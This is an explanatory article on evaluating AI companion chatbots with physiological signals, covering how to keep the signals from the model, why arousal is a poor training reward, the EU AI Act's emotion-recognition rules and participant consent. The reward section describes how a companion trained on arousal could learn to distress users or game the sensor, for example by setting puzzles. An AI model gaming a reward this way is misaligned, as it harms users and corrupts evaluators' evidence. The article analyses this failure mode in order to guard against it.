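Giving the companion the signals would also make it harder to tell cause from effect. If it sent gentle messages mainly when skin conductance was high, an evaluator could wrongly conclude that gentleness agitates people. Conductance also tends to fall on its own after a peak, so the same messages could seem to calm users even if they had no effect.

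A companion app may have permission to read data from a user's own watch, so the evaluator should check for this permission and turn it off before the test. Connecting a sensor to a chatbot is not difficult. AlphaGalileo's *When Machines Learn to Feel*, an October 2025 press release, describes an interface that Morris Gellisch and Boris Burr built to send live heart data from a chest strap to GPT-4. The model adapted its output to how the heart reacted to easier and harder mental tasks. Gellisch calls this a proof of concept, not a validated study.

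The recordings should go to a computer with no connection to the model. *Sensed but Not Told* recommends keeping a log of which signals were available, when the model received them and which instructions were active. In an evaluation, this log should show that the model received no signals. Any instructions to adapt to the user's bodily state should also be removed, because they could change the replies even without the data.

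If the companion normally uses bodily signals, the evaluator can test that feature separately. One group would talk to a companion that receives their own signals, another would talk to one that receives a recording of someone else's, and both would get the same instructions. Heart rate and skin conductance could not then serve as independent checks on the ratings, but the comparison would show whether accurate signals make any difference to users.

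### Why arousal is a poor reward

Developers often train a model by giving each reply a numerical reward, so that the model learns to produce replies that earn more. Physiological arousal would be convenient as a reward because it is available every second and users don't have to answer anything, but it doesn't distinguish delight from distress, so a companion trained on it could learn to cause either.

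The coordinates given earlier for states on Russell's circle show that the problem would remain even if a sensor could measure felt arousal perfectly. Suppose teasing a user leads to excitement 30 percent of the time and distress 70 percent, while listening patiently always leads to relief.

| Reply | Average arousal | Average valence |
|---|---|---|
| Teasing | 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.7 × 0.71 ≈ 0.72 | 0.3 × 0.66 − 0.7 × 0.71 ≈ −0.30 |
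| Patient listening | −0.64 | 0.77 |

Training on arousal would favour teasing, although teasing makes most users feel worse. It could also favour arguments or alarming news, if these reliably raised arousal.

If the evaluation rewarded calm instead, the companion would score best by being dull, because boredom has an arousal of about −0.87, lower than that of relief. Rewarding the sum of valence and arousal would favor excitement over comfort. Excitement would score 0.66 + 0.75 = 1.41, relief 0.77 − 0.64 = 0.13 and distress −0.71 + 0.71 = 0. Moving a distressed user to relief would therefore raise the score by only 0.13, while moving them to excitement would raise it by 1.41.

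A real sensor makes this worse, because the companion could also earn reward by raising the signal in ways unrelated to feeling. It might learn to ask for long spoken answers, set difficult puzzles or suggest that the user walk around while talking. Nobody would have to design this behaviour, because training would reinforce replies that happened to raise the signal.

If a developer has trained a companion to raise skin conductance, higher skin conductance is much weaker evidence of how users react to the companion, just as an exam is a poorer test of students who have seen the questions. An evaluator should therefore ask whether the developer used bodily signals to train the companion or to choose between versions of it.

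### The EU's rules on emotion recognition

In the European Union, such an evaluation may fall under the AI Act. *Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, defines an emotion recognition system as an AI system whose purpose is to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Its definition of biometric data covers physiological as well as physical and behavioural characteristics.

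Two examples in the European Commission's *Biometrics* closely resemble a companion evaluation. One is a smartwatch that uses data such as heart rate or voice to monitor whether its wearer is sad, happy or bored, which counts as emotion recognition even if only the wearer sees the result. The other is a system that measures players' excitement or frustration from their faces and posture to improve a game. Detecting drowsiness in drivers does not count, because fatigue is a physical state.

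A classifier that labels users of a companion as distressed or happy would therefore probably fall under the definition. It is easier to argue that a program falls outside it if the program only counts skin conductance responses and doesn't infer an emotion from them. Calling the output "arousal" instead of "excitement" may not avoid the rules if the purpose is still to find out how users feel.

Different parts of the Act apply from different dates.

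| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on AI that infers emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to inform people exposed to an emotion recognition system | 2 August 2026 |
| Requirements for high-risk systems, which include emotion recognition | 2 December 2027 |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, set the last date. Systems already on the market by that date will generally have to meet the high-risk requirements only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The ban already applies, so a company should take legal advice before inferring the emotions of pupils or employees who use a companion at school or work.

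The duty to inform falls on whoever uses the system professionally, which could be the evaluator. The European Commission's *Article 50* requires clear information no later than a person's first exposure to the system, and compliance with data protection law. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the duty covers later analysis as well as real-time analysis. An evaluator who records signals today and runs a classifier on them next month still has to tell participants. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

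The Act exempts AI systems that researchers develop and put into service solely for scientific research. A university experiment may qualify, but a company that tests its own companion to improve or sell it should not assume that its tests do. Data protection law applies in both cases.

### Informed consent

The duty to inform does not require an explanation of why the system is running, so informed consent requires more. Participants should know before they agree which signals the evaluator records, what these can and cannot reveal, who will see them and how long the evaluator will keep them. They should also know that the companion will not receive the signals. *Sensed but Not Told* concealed the sensing during the first two conversations because concealment was part of what it tested, a reason that does not apply to a companion evaluation. An ethics committee approved the concealment,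 and participants received an explanation at the end.

Telling people that a system uses their signals may not help them notice its effects. One participant in that experiment knew about the sensing in the later conversations but "couldn't really tell what it was doing with it". Consent to a companion that adapts to these signals would therefore require a concrete explanation of how its replies may change, and a way to turn off the adaptation while keeping the companion.

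*Exploring Expert Perspectives on Wearable-Triggered LLM Conversational Support for Daily Stress Management* (Dongre, Neupane and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 15 mental health experts about a prototype that starts a chat when a wearable appears to detect stress. The stress events were simulated, so the interviews do not show how well detection works. Some experts wanted the chatbot to explain whether heart rate or movement had triggered the message, and to let users delete detected events and sensitive conversations. They also warned that people may give more authority to a chatbot that seems to have read signals from their body.

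The same could happen in an evaluation if the evaluator tells a participant that their body "showed stress" during a conversation. The participant may start to doubt an accurate memory of having enjoyed it. The evaluator should collect all the ratings before discussing any recording, and then describe what it shows as a change in sweating or heart rate with several possible causes.

Participants should consent separately to the replay, because watching a conversation about a breakup can be harder than having it. They should be free to skip any part without losing their payment, and someone trained to respond to distress should be available during the visit. A heart recording may reveal an irregular heartbeat, so the evaluator should decide beforehand whether anyone qualified will examine the recordings and how to tell participants about a possible problem. If a participant withdraws, the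 evaluator should delete the conversation along with the signals, since its text may identify the participant and the people they talked about.
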